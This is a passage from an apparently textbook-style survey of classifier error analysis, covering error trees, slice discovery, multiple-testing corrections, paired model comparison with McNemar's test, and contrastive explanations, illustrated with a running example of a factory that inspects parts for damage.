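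Still, the recidivism experiment shows a similar gap. With the plain-label matrix, people correctly answered about 90% of the questions about single counts, but only 58% of those about new cases. Most could find the right cell, so poor legibility is unlikely to explain all the mistakes about new cases. Some people may have divided by the wrong total, and others may not have realised that a rate from past cases can serve as an estimate for a new one. The experiment can't separate these causes, but a future study could do so by asking people what a false positive rate means before showing them any display.

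The improvement from plain labels suggests that readers make many of the simpler errors because they don't know the terms, which a designer can fix by changing the words. Other gaps in understanding are harder to fix in the display. Several of the 18 participants in the Classee study asked whether the test data were representative, or how the classifier worked, before they would predict its errors in practice, and a chart of four counts can't show either.

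Experience can also make up for an awkward display. In a small study for *MLMC*, the tool for classifiers that assign several tags, participants answered five questions about different classifiers. One participant who claimed good knowledge of classifiers answered all five correctly using only a spreadsheet of confusion matrices. One person's result is weak evidence, but a study that recruits mostly experts could easily miss problems that beginners would have.

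People can also answer wrongly because they misunderstand the question. *Testing the Test* (2024) examined tests of how well specialists read charts. One participant hesitated over a question about "men" because the chart didn't mention them, and references to US geography confused others. Shen and colleagues tried their questions on four volunteers and reworded several, but questions about rates are easy to misread even when carefully written. "What share of sound parts does Model A flag?" and "What share of flagged parts are sound?" differ only slightly in wording, yet the answers are 0.10 and 0.53. A participant who answers 0.53 to the first question may have read the chart correctly but misread the question.

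## Trees that divide the data by where the model fails

Readers need more than Model A's matrix to find out where its 110 errors are concentrated. An error tree can show this by splitting the photographs by features such as the lighting or the camera, whereas a frequency tree splits them by their actual and predicted classes.

### How to build an error tree

The factory needs its test results and a record of each photograph's features, but not the model itself. There are three steps:

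1. Mark each photograph as right or wrong, depending on whether the predicted class matches the actual one.
2. Fit a small decision tree that predicts this mark from the features. At each step, the algorithm tries every available split and keeps the one that best separates errors from correct predictions.
3. For each group in the tree, show the error rate and the error coverage, which is the group's share of all errors.

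Suppose the factory took 200 of its photographs in dim light, and 66 of the errors are among them. If the tree splits by lighting first, the result is:

| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 110 | 11% | 100% |
| Dim light | 200 | 66 | 33% | 60% |
| Other light | 800 | 44 | 5.5% | 40% |

Both percentages matter because a group of four photographs with three errors would have an error rate of 75%, but correcting those three would remove less than 3% of all errors.

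A common way to choose the best split is mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces the uncertainty about whether a prediction is wrong. For an error rate p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Before the split, the entropy is H(0.11) = 0.50 bits. After splitting on lighting, the weighted average is 0.2 × H(0.33) + 0.8 × H(0.055) = 0.43 bits, a gain of 0.07 bits. The algorithm compares this with the gain from every other feature, splits on the feature with the largest gain, and repeats the process within each group.

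A tree can be useful even if it predicts individual errors poorly. Two thirds of the dim photographs are classified correctly, so this tree would predict "right" for both groups and identify none of the errors. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores a tree by averaging the error rates of its final groups, weighted by error coverage. Model A's tree scores 0.33 × 0.60 + 0.055 × 0.40 = 0.22. If you pick one of the 110 errors at random, the expected error rate of its group is 22%, twice the overall rate.

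### From image captions to a general tool

*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) uses error trees to study a system that captions photographs. One part of the system detects objects and activities, another turns them into possible captions, and a third picks the best caption. Crowd workers judged the captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% satisfactory. Pandora, the paper's method, sorts the images by topic and fits a tree to each topic. Some trees use image content as features, and others use the quality or confidence of each part of the system.

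The trees showed that, among images the system associated with baseball, the caption was usually wrong if the detector had also reported a kite. The detector reported a cat in 20% of images, although only 3.8% contained one, so a reported cat was usually a mistake by the detector.

A single tree for all the images, based on the content workers had listed, predicted whether a caption was satisfactory with 59.7% accuracy, barely better than the 57.8% from always answering yes. Separate trees for each topic reached 75.6%, but some of this gain comes from the topics themselves. For example, workers approved of every caption in the vegetables group, so a tree could be perfectly accurate there without any splits. The snowboarding tree is more convincing because it reached 95%, compared with 75% from always answering yes.

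Photographs rarely come with a list of readable features, and asking people to write one is expensive. Barlow, from Singla and colleagues, instead takes features from a second neural network trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool it. Features from such networks tend to be easier for people to recognise. Barlow selects the 20 features with the most mutual information with the classifier's failures and fits a tree with at most three levels. To show what a feature means, it displays the images with the highest values for it, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and altered images that exaggerate the feature.

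In one example, a classifier got 30.9% of purse images wrong. The error rate was 41.8% for images with a low value for a feature that seems to detect buckles, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors. It follows that these images make up about 47% of the purse images, and that the error rate for the rest is 21%. The classifier therefore seems to rely too much on buckles, but it also fails on many purses that have them.

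Barlow fits and scores each tree on the same images, which tends to exaggerate the differences. But the gap here is 21 percentage points between two groups of more than 600 images each, which is far too large to be due to chance. The images come from the classifier's training data, though, so the error rates may differ on new photographs.

Singla and colleagues also asked 312 crowd workers to describe 1,200 visualised features. The workers rated how easy each feature was to describe and how confident they were in their description, and both average ratings were above 3 for more than 800 features. Fourteen practitioners at Microsoft each examined two trees. All could describe the features in at least one tree, and 10 could do so for both. But the first tree used features that crowd workers had found easy to describe, and people can be confident in a description that is wrong.

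Microsoft later released an error tree for tables of data. According to Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, a darker red node has a higher error rate, its filled portion shows its error coverage, and a thicker line leading to it means more cases. In Model A's tree, the dim-light node would be dark red, 60% full and at the end of a thin line. Users can also choose one or two features themselves and see the error rates in a heatmap, which works well if they already suspect the right features.

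In *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, Besmira Nushi (2021) demonstrates the tool on a simple classifier that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The classifier's error rate is 23.65% overall but 96.77% for married people with more than 12 years of education and a capital gain above 4,401. Because there are only two classes, reversing every prediction for this group would make nearly all of them correct. The line thickness and the printed count show whether the group's error rate reflects 30 errors among 31 people or 300 among 310.

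### Other reasons for a high error rate

Errors can be common in dim light without the light causing them, so if the factory buys better lamps because of Model A's tree, the errors may continue.

The dim photographs may contain more damaged parts. Model A gets 20% of damaged parts wrong and only 10% of sound ones, so a group with more damaged parts would have a higher error rate even if lighting made no difference. This can't fully explain the 33% error rate, because even a group of only damaged parts would have a rate of 20%, but it could easily explain a rate of 15%. Barlow avoids the problem by fitting one tree to the images that belong to a class and another to the images the model assigned to it. The factory could similarly fit one tree to its damaged parts and another to its sound ones.

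The camera could also be responsible. Suppose one camera took 190 of the 200 dim photographs and hardly any of the others. Splitting by camera would separate the errors almost as well as splitting by lighting. But once the tree has split by lighting, the camera adds little and may never appear, so people may not think to check it for a fault such as a dirty lens. Changing a few test photographs could also put the camera at the top instead of lighting. Nushi and colleagues warn that these trees are not unique and often omit correlated features. They suggest removing a feature and fitting the tree again, or ranking all the features by mutual information.

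Neither remedy can show which feature is responsible. The factory would need dim photographs from its other cameras, or well-lit ones from the suspect camera, to find out. It could also compare failures with closely matched successes.

Choosing one split at a time can miss combinations of features. Imagine a different test with 250 photographs in each of four groups:

| | Dim light | Other light |
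|---|---|---|
| Gears | 50 errors (20%) | 5 errors (2%) |
| Brackets | 5 errors (2%) | 50 errors (20%) |

The error rate is 11% in both dim and other light, and 11% for both gears and brackets. Neither lighting nor part type separates the errors by itself, so the algorithm has no basis for splitting on either first, even though the two together separate the errors well.

A tree can only use recorded features. If the factory did not record lighting, the tree might split by time of day instead, or find nothing. Some failures may not occur in the test set. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) recommends collecting reports from people for such failures, and using methods like Pandora to find systematic errors in existing data with less manual work.

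### Patterns that appear by chance

The more groups an analyst searches, the more will look bad by chance. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) present *Divisi*, a tool that searches for slices defined by rules using up to three features, such as dim photographs of gears from one camera. They point out that 100 features with two values each produce more than 1.3 million such rules.

With an overall error rate of 11%, a random set of 20 photographs has about a 1.8% chance of containing six or more errors. If the factory searched 1,000 meaningless slices of this size, it could therefore expect about 18 to have error rates of 30% or more, nearly as high as the dim-light group's.

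One safeguard is the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction that keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The gap between Model A's dim photographs and the rest is about 11 standard errors, so it would still be significant after correcting for all 1.3 million rules. Six errors in 20 photographs would not be significant after correcting for even ten rules.

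Another safeguard is to search one part of the data and check the results on the rest. *Divisi* does this with a discovery set and an evaluation set. If a slice looked bad only by luck, its error rate in the evaluation set will probably be close to average. However, splitting Model A's test set in half would leave only about 55 errors in each part, which makes small slices hard to confirm. The check also becomes less reliable if someone repeatedly re-ranks the slices using the evaluation set, as *Divisi* allows, and keeps the top result, because this again favors slices that look bad by luck. Checking the final choice on new photographs would be safer.

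*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a toolbox for testing subgroups more rigorously, mainly in medical imaging. It requires a table of predictions, actual classes and other recorded data, but no access to the model. The user sets a minimum group size and the maximum number of features to combine. The toolbox adds confidence intervals to the scores and runs permutation tests, which shuffle the cases between groups many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results.

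Comparing every pair of groups would require a huge number of tests, so meval compares each group with its complement, which it defines as the cases that differ on every feature used. The complement of dim gears is brackets in other light, and meval leaves out the remaining photographs. This saves tests, but it doesn't show which feature matters, since the model would do worse on dim gears than on well-lit brackets even if only the lighting had an effect. It can also miss a pattern completely, as in the four-group example above, where dim gears and their complement both have an error rate of 20% and the test would find no difference.

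The toolbox is good at showing that an accuracy gap can have more than one cause. In a study of skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. AUROC, the probability that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one, didn't differ significantly. In a study of chest X-rays, a model wrongly reported "no finding" more often for some racial groups than others. AUROC again didn't differ significantly, and the ROC curves were similar, which suggests that much of the gap came from using the same threshold for everyone. These results don't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group, because a test can miss a real difference.

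### Finding slices without recorded features

Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of errors when nobody has recorded useful features. A neural network first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The algorithm then looks for clusters of images that the model often misclassifies. *Domino*, for example, uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and text. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems based on language models, describes a variant that compares the average embeddings of correctly classified and misclassified images in a class. Images that lack the attributes typical of the correctly classified ones become a candidate slice.

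Such an algorithm might give the factory 20 photographs without saying what they have in common, so a person has to work that out. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get it right. They showed 12 sets of 20 images to each of 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The sets came from *Domino*, from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. For each set, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

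The researchers then collected images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that type of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
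| *Domino* | 73% |

Only the difference between *Domino* and random errors was statistically significant. The check might also have favoured *Domino*, since the researchers used CLIP to find the matching images. Still, 73% is a big improvement, although about a quarter of the descriptions would have led a developer to work on the wrong problem.

Descriptions that matched more of the images were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select for errors. If Model A misclassified 20 photographs of rusty brackets, an algorithm could group them into a convincing slice, even if the model classified hundreds of other rusty brackets correctly.

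Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each set. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets from the two algorithms, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Several participants wanted to see more images, and one wanted to search for others that fitted the description, which would have helped to expose false patterns.

*Divisi* makes this kind of checking easier when readable features are available, because users can remove a condition from a rule and see how the numbers change. In one example, Sivaraman and colleagues examined how often two language model responses to the same prompt were both unsafe. The rate was 84% for prompts with words from both a law-enforcement group and a group containing "law" and "laws". Removing the second condition lowered the rate only to 80%, while removing the first lowered it to 52%,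 so the second condition added little.

Thirteen data scientists tried *Divisi* for about an hour each while thinking aloud. One task was to find where a model made errors in predicting airline passengers' satisfaction. Eight noticed that it was often wrong about passengers outside the loyalty programme. Nine used a map that shows how much the slices overlap, and one of them said it revealed that the chosen slices left out many of the errors. Five wondered whether some of the patterns were due to chance or to misleading correlations. The study didn't compare *Divisi* with another tool, so it shows how people use *Divisi* but not whether it helps them find more real problems.

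### Letting a language model name the slices

Recent methods use language models to describe failures. *TRUE* (2026) describes errors in language models' reasoning by comparing wrong answers with reference solutions and summarising where they diverge. For images, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the descriptions before looking for the slices, reversing the usual order. A language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", using general knowledge and captions of images from the data. A second model, which can read images, then scores how well each case fits each condition.

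GH-ESD keeps a condition only if errors become more common as images match it better. This is stricter than looking for a high error rate, which could come from badly matched images. However, the main version of the test uses the steepest trend found in any stretch of the ranked cases, so a meaningless condition gets many chances to pass. On a benchmark of object detection errors, the method's precision among its top ten results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the baseline. The benchmark excluded all errors outside the slices that experts had defined, so the task was cleaner than it would be in a factory.

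*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that involves a person without requiring them to label everything. An algorithm chooses errors that probably belong together, and the person checks whether they do. In tests on classifiers of toxic comments, the best versions needed only 2% to 10% of the available labels to identify several slices with competitive accuracy.

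Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* to using any outside model to explain errors, because its description may be unrelated to how the classifier made its decision. They work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict readable concepts and then use those to predict the class. A model for the factory might predict "thin dark line" and "shadow" before deciding whether a part is damaged. CB-SLICE changes the predicted concepts one at a time to find which most affect the final prediction, then groups errors that involve similar concept mistakes into slices. If many false alarms came from failing to recognise shadows, their slice would have "shadow" as a keyword.

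This method ties the explanation to the model's actual calculations, but it only works for models built this way, and someone has to supply the concepts for training. The factory couldn't use it on Model A without replacing the classifier. The method also assumes that errors usually start when the model misrecognises a concept, so it could miss cases where the model recognises a shadow correctly and still calls the part damaged.

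## Comparing two models or two groups side by side

Suppose the factory trains a second classifier, Model B, and runs it on the same 1,000 photographs as Model A:

| | Model A | Model B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| False negatives | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| False positives | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| True negatives | 810 | 820 | +10 |

Both models make 110 errors, for an accuracy of 0.89 each. Model B misses 10 more damaged parts and raises 10 fewer false alarms. Someone who saw only these counts might conclude that the models treat nearly all the photographs alike, and that Model B is only slightly more reluctant to flag a part.

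To find out, the factory has to pair the results photograph by photograph:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually damaged | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Actually sound | 780 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 900 |
| Total | 840 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 1,000 |

The models disagree about 100 photographs, but a reader can't tell this from the two confusion matrices or the differences between them. The same matrices could come from models that disagree about as few as 20 photographs or as many as 220, depending on how much their errors overlap.

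The overlap matters if the factory is considering using both models. Inspecting every part that either model flags would catch 90 of the 100 damaged parts, with 120 false alarms. Inspecting only the parts that both models flag would catch 60, with 50 false alarms. These figures cannot be calculated from the two matrices alone. The paired table needs no more access than a confusion matrix does, but both models' predictions for each photograph must have been saved. *Prayatul Matrix* (Biswas, 2022) also argues for comparing models on individual cases, because some cases are harder than others and a score for the whole data set ignores this.

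### What McNemar's test can establish

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether two models differ in accuracy on the same cases. It ignores the 840 photographs that both models get right and the 60 that both get wrong, since these don't favour either model. Let b be the number of cases that only Model A gets right and c the number that only Model B gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these cases is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

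χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are both 50, so the statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1. A split of 65 to 35 would have given a statistic of 9 and a p-value of about 0.003. When there are few disagreements, it's safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The test detects an imbalance between b and c, not how large they are, so a p-value of 1 does not mean that the models make the same errors. The p-value would also have been 1 if each model had been right on one photograph that the other got wrong and they had agreed on the remaining 998.

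Equal test scores don't prove that two models are equally accurate, and the more the models disagree, the less certain it is that they are. With 100 disagreements, a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points. With only two disagreements, it would run from about −0.3 to +0.3.

The test also counts every error equally, which the factory may not want. Among the damaged parts, only Model A was right on 20 and only Model B was right on 10, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.10. Model A may well be better at finding damage, but the factory would need to photograph more damaged parts to be confident.

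The two models also tend to fail on the same photographs. They share 60 errors, but would share only about 14 if their errors were unrelated within each class (20 × 30 / 100 = 6 among the damaged parts and 90 × 80 / 900 = 8 among the sound ones). Some photographs seem to be hard for both models, or the inspector may have mislabelled them, so these 60 are a good place to start checking the labels.

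### Two matrices, an overlay or a drawn difference

The simplest way to compare two models is to put their confusion matrices side by side. With two classes, the reader has to compare four pairs of numbers, which is manageable, but with ten classes there are 100. Both matrices need the same class order and colour scale. If cases can have several labels, the matrices may even have different rows and columns. *MLMC* points out that the software must first collect every combination of labels that occurs in any classifier's predictions, because otherwise the matrix size would vary between classifiers.

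Superposing two matrices is harder, because each cell can have only one colour. One solution in *Comparative Layouts Revisited* is to overlay two heatmaps with cells of different sizes, so that both colours stay visible. This would be little help with Models A and B, because the shades for 20 and 30 misses would be almost identical on a scale that runs to 820. Two dots on a shared axis, at 20% and 30% of the damaged parts, would make the difference much clearer, but the chart gets crowded if it includes every kind of error.

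The third option is to draw the difference between the two confusion matrices. Some software makes this easy. In sklearn-evaluation's *Comparison* feature, a developer adds two plots to see both sets of values, or subtracts one from the other to see the change. For Models A and B, all four differences have a size of 10, so all four cells would be equally dark, even though the 10 additional misses are a 50% increase and the 10 additional true negatives are an increase of about 1%. The signs are also awkward to read, because +10 is better on the diagonal and worse everywhere else.

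Pommé, Bourqui and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Confusion Matrix*, designed a matrix for comparing two models. It keeps the usual grid but uses colour to show the differences in performance for each class. If colour marked the better model in each cell, for example, the "damaged" row would have Model A's colour and the "sound" row would have Model B's, which is easier to interpret than a mixture of plus and minus signs. In an evaluation, users compared two models more efficiently with the Relative Confusion Matrix than with two variants of the ordinary one.

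That is useful evidence for drawing the relationship instead of leaving readers to work it out. But a matrix of differences between classes still can't show that 100 photographs changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *ML-ModelExplorer* (2020), a tool that compares several models by their overall scores, their errors in each class and their individual confusions, has the same limit wherever it relies on the matrices. To show these changes, the designer has to start from the paired table, and four bars, for 840, 50, 50 and 60 photographs, would be enough.

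### What experiments on layout have found

Most advice about layouts rests on designers' intuition. *Face to Face* (Ondov, Jardine and colleagues, 2018) tested some of it in four online experiments with 50 people each. Participants saw two sets of values in one of up to five arrangements: one chart above the other, side by side, side by side with one chart mirrored, overlaid, or a single chart that changed from the first set to the second.

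In three of the experiments, which used bars, sloping lines and ring-shaped charts, participants had 1.5 seconds to see which value had changed most. In the fourth, they saw two pairs of bar charts and picked the pair whose charts were more alike. Each correct answer made the next trial harder, and each wrong answer made it easier by three times as much, so the difficulty should settle where people are right 75% of the time. With a good layout, people can still detect small differences at that point.

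| Question | Chart | Best layout | Effect of mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which value changed most? | Bars | Animation, followed by overlay | Better than ordinary side by side |
| Which value changed most? | Sloping lines | Overlay | No clear benefit |
| Which value changed most? | Rings | Animation | No clear benefit |
| Which pair is more alike? | Bars | Mirrored | Better than ordinary side by side |

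In the first experiment, people needed a much easier setting with some layouts than with others. The averages were 0.35 for animated bars, 0.59 for mirrored bars and 0.64 for ordinary side-by-side bars, on a scale where 0.75 was the easiest. Some participants kept making mistakes even at 0.75, especially when one chart was above the other, so the weaker layouts may be worse than these averages indicate.

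It is less certain that mirroring helps people judge similarity. To identify the more similar of two pairs of charts, people needed that pair to have a correlation of 0.70 when the charts were mirrored and 0.75 when they were not. The other pair had a correlation of 0.20. The difference between 0.70 and 0.75 had a p-value of 0.04, and the corresponding difference in accuracy was not quite significant.

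If these results carry over, a developer who wants to know which of seven error types changed most between two models should overlay the bars. To see whether the models have similar error profiles, the developer might try mirroring them. But people who analyse classifiers usually have more than 1.5 seconds to look at a chart. Ondov and colleagues also asked two microbiologists to try animated, mirrored and side-by-side charts of real data. Both found that animation made differences stand out but preferred static charts for their own work. One liked side-by-side charts best and the other mirrored ones.

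The experiments didn't include a chart of computed differences. Such a chart would probably be one of the best designs for finding the biggest change, since the reader would only have to find the longest bar. The experiments also didn't include matrices, where the reader has to compare shades instead of lengths.

Layout may influence which comparisons people make. Xiong, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Arrangements of Bar Charts Influence Comparisons in Viewer Takeaways*, showed people the same kind of data in four arrangements and asked them to type out the patterns they noticed. They also asked visualisation experts which arrangement they would use to encourage each type of comparison. The experts' choices only sometimes matched what viewers had noticed. A designer who wants readers to compare Model A with Model B, rather than damaged parts with sound ones, should therefore test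 the layout by asking a few readers what they see.

### From a count of disagreements to the cases

Once the factory knows that the models differ on 100 photographs, it will want to look at those photographs. Panavas and colleagues built SetMLVis to do this with models that detect objects in images. SetMLVis matches the models' detections with each other before checking them against the correct labels, whereas the usual procedure is to score each model against the labels and then compare the scores.

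The main chart has one bar for each combination of models, with filled dots underneath to show which models made the detection. Clicking a bar shows its images. In one example, a single bar collects the cases where two of the models draw a box around a dog's head instead of the whole dog. The chart can handle more models than a Venn diagram, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added model, from 4 for two models to 16 for four and 1,024 for ten.

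Eight graduate students tried five tasks with SetMLVis and with FiftyOne, an established tool that has similar image views but no chart of sets. They had five minutes for each task:

| Task | Correct with FiftyOne | Correct with SetMLVis |
|---|---|---|
| Find which two models share the most detections | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Find a car that only two of the four models detect | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find errors that only one model makes | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
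| Find a pattern in one model's false positives | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find objects that all four models get wrong | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Summary scores don't show whether models correctly detect the same objects. As one participant asked, "how do I know that they are the same true positives?" With FiftyOne, participants could find out only by going through the images one by one. Even with SetMLVis, most participants failed the first task because they misunderstood a button and counted only the detections that no other model shared.

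Panavas and colleagues used McNemar's test on these results, this time to compare two tools instead of two models. The participant succeeded only with SetMLVis in 9 of the 40 pairs of attempts, and only with FiftyOne in none. If the tools were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent and all 40 came from only eight people. Two of SetMLVis's designers also judged which answers were correct. Still, SetMLVis had a large advantage in finding patterns, and participants reported less mental effort with it, though many preferred FiftyOne for exploring one model at a time.

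*Boxer*, in which every bar and matrix cell is clickable, lets users build such sets themselves. It allows two selections at a time, one cyan and one magenta, and marks both on every other chart. If Model A's 110 errors were selected in cyan and Model B's 110 in magenta, a small diagram would show 50 photographs that only Model A got wrong, 60 that both got wrong and 50 that only Model B got wrong. Clicking the middle part would select the 60 shared errors, and a chart of the lighting would then show how many of these came from dim photographs. Users can also take the union of two selections or subtract one from the other, and use the result in the next step.

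Gleicher and colleagues give an example in which equal accuracy is misleading. A classifier assigned plays from 1470 to 1660 to one of four genres using five measurements of their language. To find out which measurements mattered, the researchers changed each one slightly and ran the classifier again. Changing either the DirectAddress or the PersonProperty measurement left the accuracy about the same, from which people would usually conclude that the classifier didn't depend much on either.

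Selecting the plays that the classifier had originally got right and those it had got wrong showed that the two changes had different effects. After the change to DirectAddress, the classifier was right and wrong on mostly the same plays as before. After the change to PersonProperty, it got 20% of its former errors right but made new errors on plays it had previously got right. The classifier was therefore sensitive to PersonProperty, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the total, as they do for Models A and B.

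Comparing models in pairs becomes impractical when there are many of them. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that have nearly the same accuracy but differ in structure, and often in their predictions. *VAR* (Iin, 2025) plots 152 such models, which would make 11,476 pairs. Each model is a dot, positioned by two performance measures and coloured by another. This can help developers choose a model that also does well on, say, cases with missing data. One version of the chart fills the space between the dots with estimated colours, which makes broad patterns easier to see but also colours regions with no models. Models whose dots are close together may still fail on different cases.

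### Opposite errors in two groups

The same layouts can compare one model's results for two groups of cases, but McNemar's test doesn't apply. The test needs paired results, which the factory had because models A and B classified the same photographs. Two groups contain different cases, so their results can't be paired. Groups also tend to differ in size, so the display should show rates along with counts.

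Similar accuracy can hide opposite errors in two groups, as Gleicher and colleagues found with the Broward County data on reoffending. Of the three classifiers they compared, C3 scored best on every measure, so an analyst who looked only at the overall scores would have chosen it. In *Boxer*, they selected Caucasian defendants in cyan and African-American defendants in magenta, and compared C3's results for the two groups. Accuracy was similar, but C3 had high precision and low recall for Caucasian defendants, so it tended to miss those who went on to reoffend. For African-American defendants, it had low precision and high recall, so it tended to wrongly predict that they would reoffend.

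The other two classifiers made more errors but distributed them more evenly. Intersecting the African-American group with the women in the data showed that C3 had a recall of zero for African-American women, meaning it identified none of those who reoffended. Its high recall for African-American defendants as a whole had hidden this. The test set had only about 1,200 people, so the zero may be based on few women, and it would be wise to check the count before acting on the result.

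Set operations can also rule out an explanation. One classifier judged whether historical documents dated from after 1642, the start of the English Civil War. Most of its errors were on documents from around that year. Many documents from the period, such as legal decrees, were short, so the classifier might have struggled because it had fewer words to go on. But when the researchers selected the short documents from those years, the classifier did better on them.

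These examples show what a skilled user can find with *Boxer*, but Gleicher and colleagues didn't test it with readers. They acknowledge that users have to know which combinations are possible and useful. An analyst who didn't think to intersect race with sex would have missed the zero recall. Searching freely through many subsets also produces false patterns, for the same reasons as with error trees.

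### Comparing scores as well as labels

Models that assign the same labels may still differ in their scores. Gleicher, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Trinary Tools for Continuously Valued Binary Classifiers*, extended *Boxer* to handle scores and called the new version CBoxer. The user sets two thresholds, which divide the cases into positive, unsure and negative. In the factory, scores above 0.7 might mean "damaged", scores below 0.3 "sound", and anything in between "ask an inspector". The user can then select any of these groups, like any other set of cases.

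Their main example compares three classifiers that predict heart disease. All three are about 87% accurate, but one, a random forest, mainly misses patients who have the disease, which is the more dangerous mistake. Another often gives extremely low scores to patients who are ill. The third, a logistic regression, does not have this problem, and its scores are well calibrated, so a middling score is a reasonable sign of doubt. The researchers chose this model and set the thresholds so that it declines to classify about 20% of patients.

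The classifier's errors were evenly distributed between men and women, which would satisfy a common test of fairness. But selecting the unsure cases showed that men were far more likely to get no prediction. If an "unsure" result leads to a further medical test, men would have more of these tests, and comparing errors alone would not reveal this. The effect also depends on the thresholds, and thresholds that look good on one set of patients may do so partly by luck. CBoxer therefore lets users set thresholds on one sample and check them on another.

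### When the outputs are free text

All of these methods require a way to tell whether two models agree. Panavas and colleagues list this among the conditions for sorting predictions into sets, together with having more than one model, the same input data and a common output format. Agreement is easy to check when the models output labels. It would be harder to check if the factory replaced its classifiers with two language models that write inspection notes. One might write "hairline crack beside the left bolt hole" and the other "possible fracture, left side". These notes may or may not mean the same thing, and a confusion matrix has no column for either.

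One way to compare two models is to have people read and group their outputs. AIFinnity, a tool for comparing two image-captioning models, works this way, and Panavas and colleagues criticise it for requiring a lot of manual exploration. Alternatively, another language model can judge which of two responses is better.

Minsuk Kahng, Ian Tenney and colleagues at Google designed *LLM Comparator* (2024) to examine the results of such judgements. A table shows the two responses to each prompt side by side, with the judge's score and written reasons. Charts beside the table show how often each model wins for different kinds of prompt, and group similar reasons. A user can select a group and read the responses behind it. Like *Boxer*, the tool combines a summary with access to single cases, but its summary counts a judge's preferences instead of errors against a reference label.

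The judge may favor whichever note it reads first. Suppose it picks that note 65% of the time, regardless of content. If Model A's note always came first, Model A would win about 65 of 100 comparisons against an equally good rival. The same split gave a p-value of 0.003 earlier, so a significance test would make the bias look like a real difference between the models. The factory can guard against this by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and recording a tie whenever the verdict changes.

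Swapping the order won't remove a preference for longer notes, or for notes that resemble the judge's own writing, because the same note benefits in either order. To detect these biases, the factory could have inspectors choose between notes in a sample of the pairs, without knowing which model wrote each note, and compare their choices with the judge's. The judge's written reasons are weaker evidence, since a judge that favours long notes may still write that it chose the more accurate one.

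For some questions, the factory doesn't need a judge of quality. If someone records only whether each note reports damage, every note has a predicted class, and the paired table and McNemar's test work as before. That label wouldn't show whether the note gives the crack's location correctly, but the factory could record that as a second label.

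## Contrastive displays of why one class was chosen over another

Comparing Models A and B can show the factory which photographs both get wrong, but not what in a photograph led to the wrong class. One way to investigate is to ask why a model chose that class rather than another. Researchers call the chosen class the fact, or P, and the alternative the foil, or Q. In *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets*, Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues (2024) describe "why P rather than Q?" as a natural question when a model makes an error.

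The obvious foil for an error, meaning the class to compare the classifier's choice with, is the actual class. If the factory's damage-type classifier labels a crack as a scratch, it is useful to explain why it chose scratch rather than crack. Explaining why it chose scratch rather than rust is less useful, because the reason might be that the photograph shows a thin line, which is also true of cracks. Model A has only two classes, so the foil is always the class it didn't choose.

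### An example with three concepts

Suppose the classifier's scores for one cracked part are sums of the evidence from three visible features, or concepts:

| Concept | Adds to "scratch" | Adds to "crack" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin dark line | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bright edge | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Forked end | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | +1 |

The classifier chose "scratch" over "crack" because of the bright edge. Without it, "scratch" would score 6 and "crack" 7. An ordinary explanation of "scratch" would put the thin line first because it supplies two thirds of the score, but the line adds just as much to "crack", so it doesn't explain the choice between them.

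A contrast shows what separates two classes, whereas a counterfactual alters the input until the prediction changes. For example, *Looking in the mirror* (2025) takes a handwritten 4 that a classifier labeled a 9 and reshapes it until the classifier labels it a 4.

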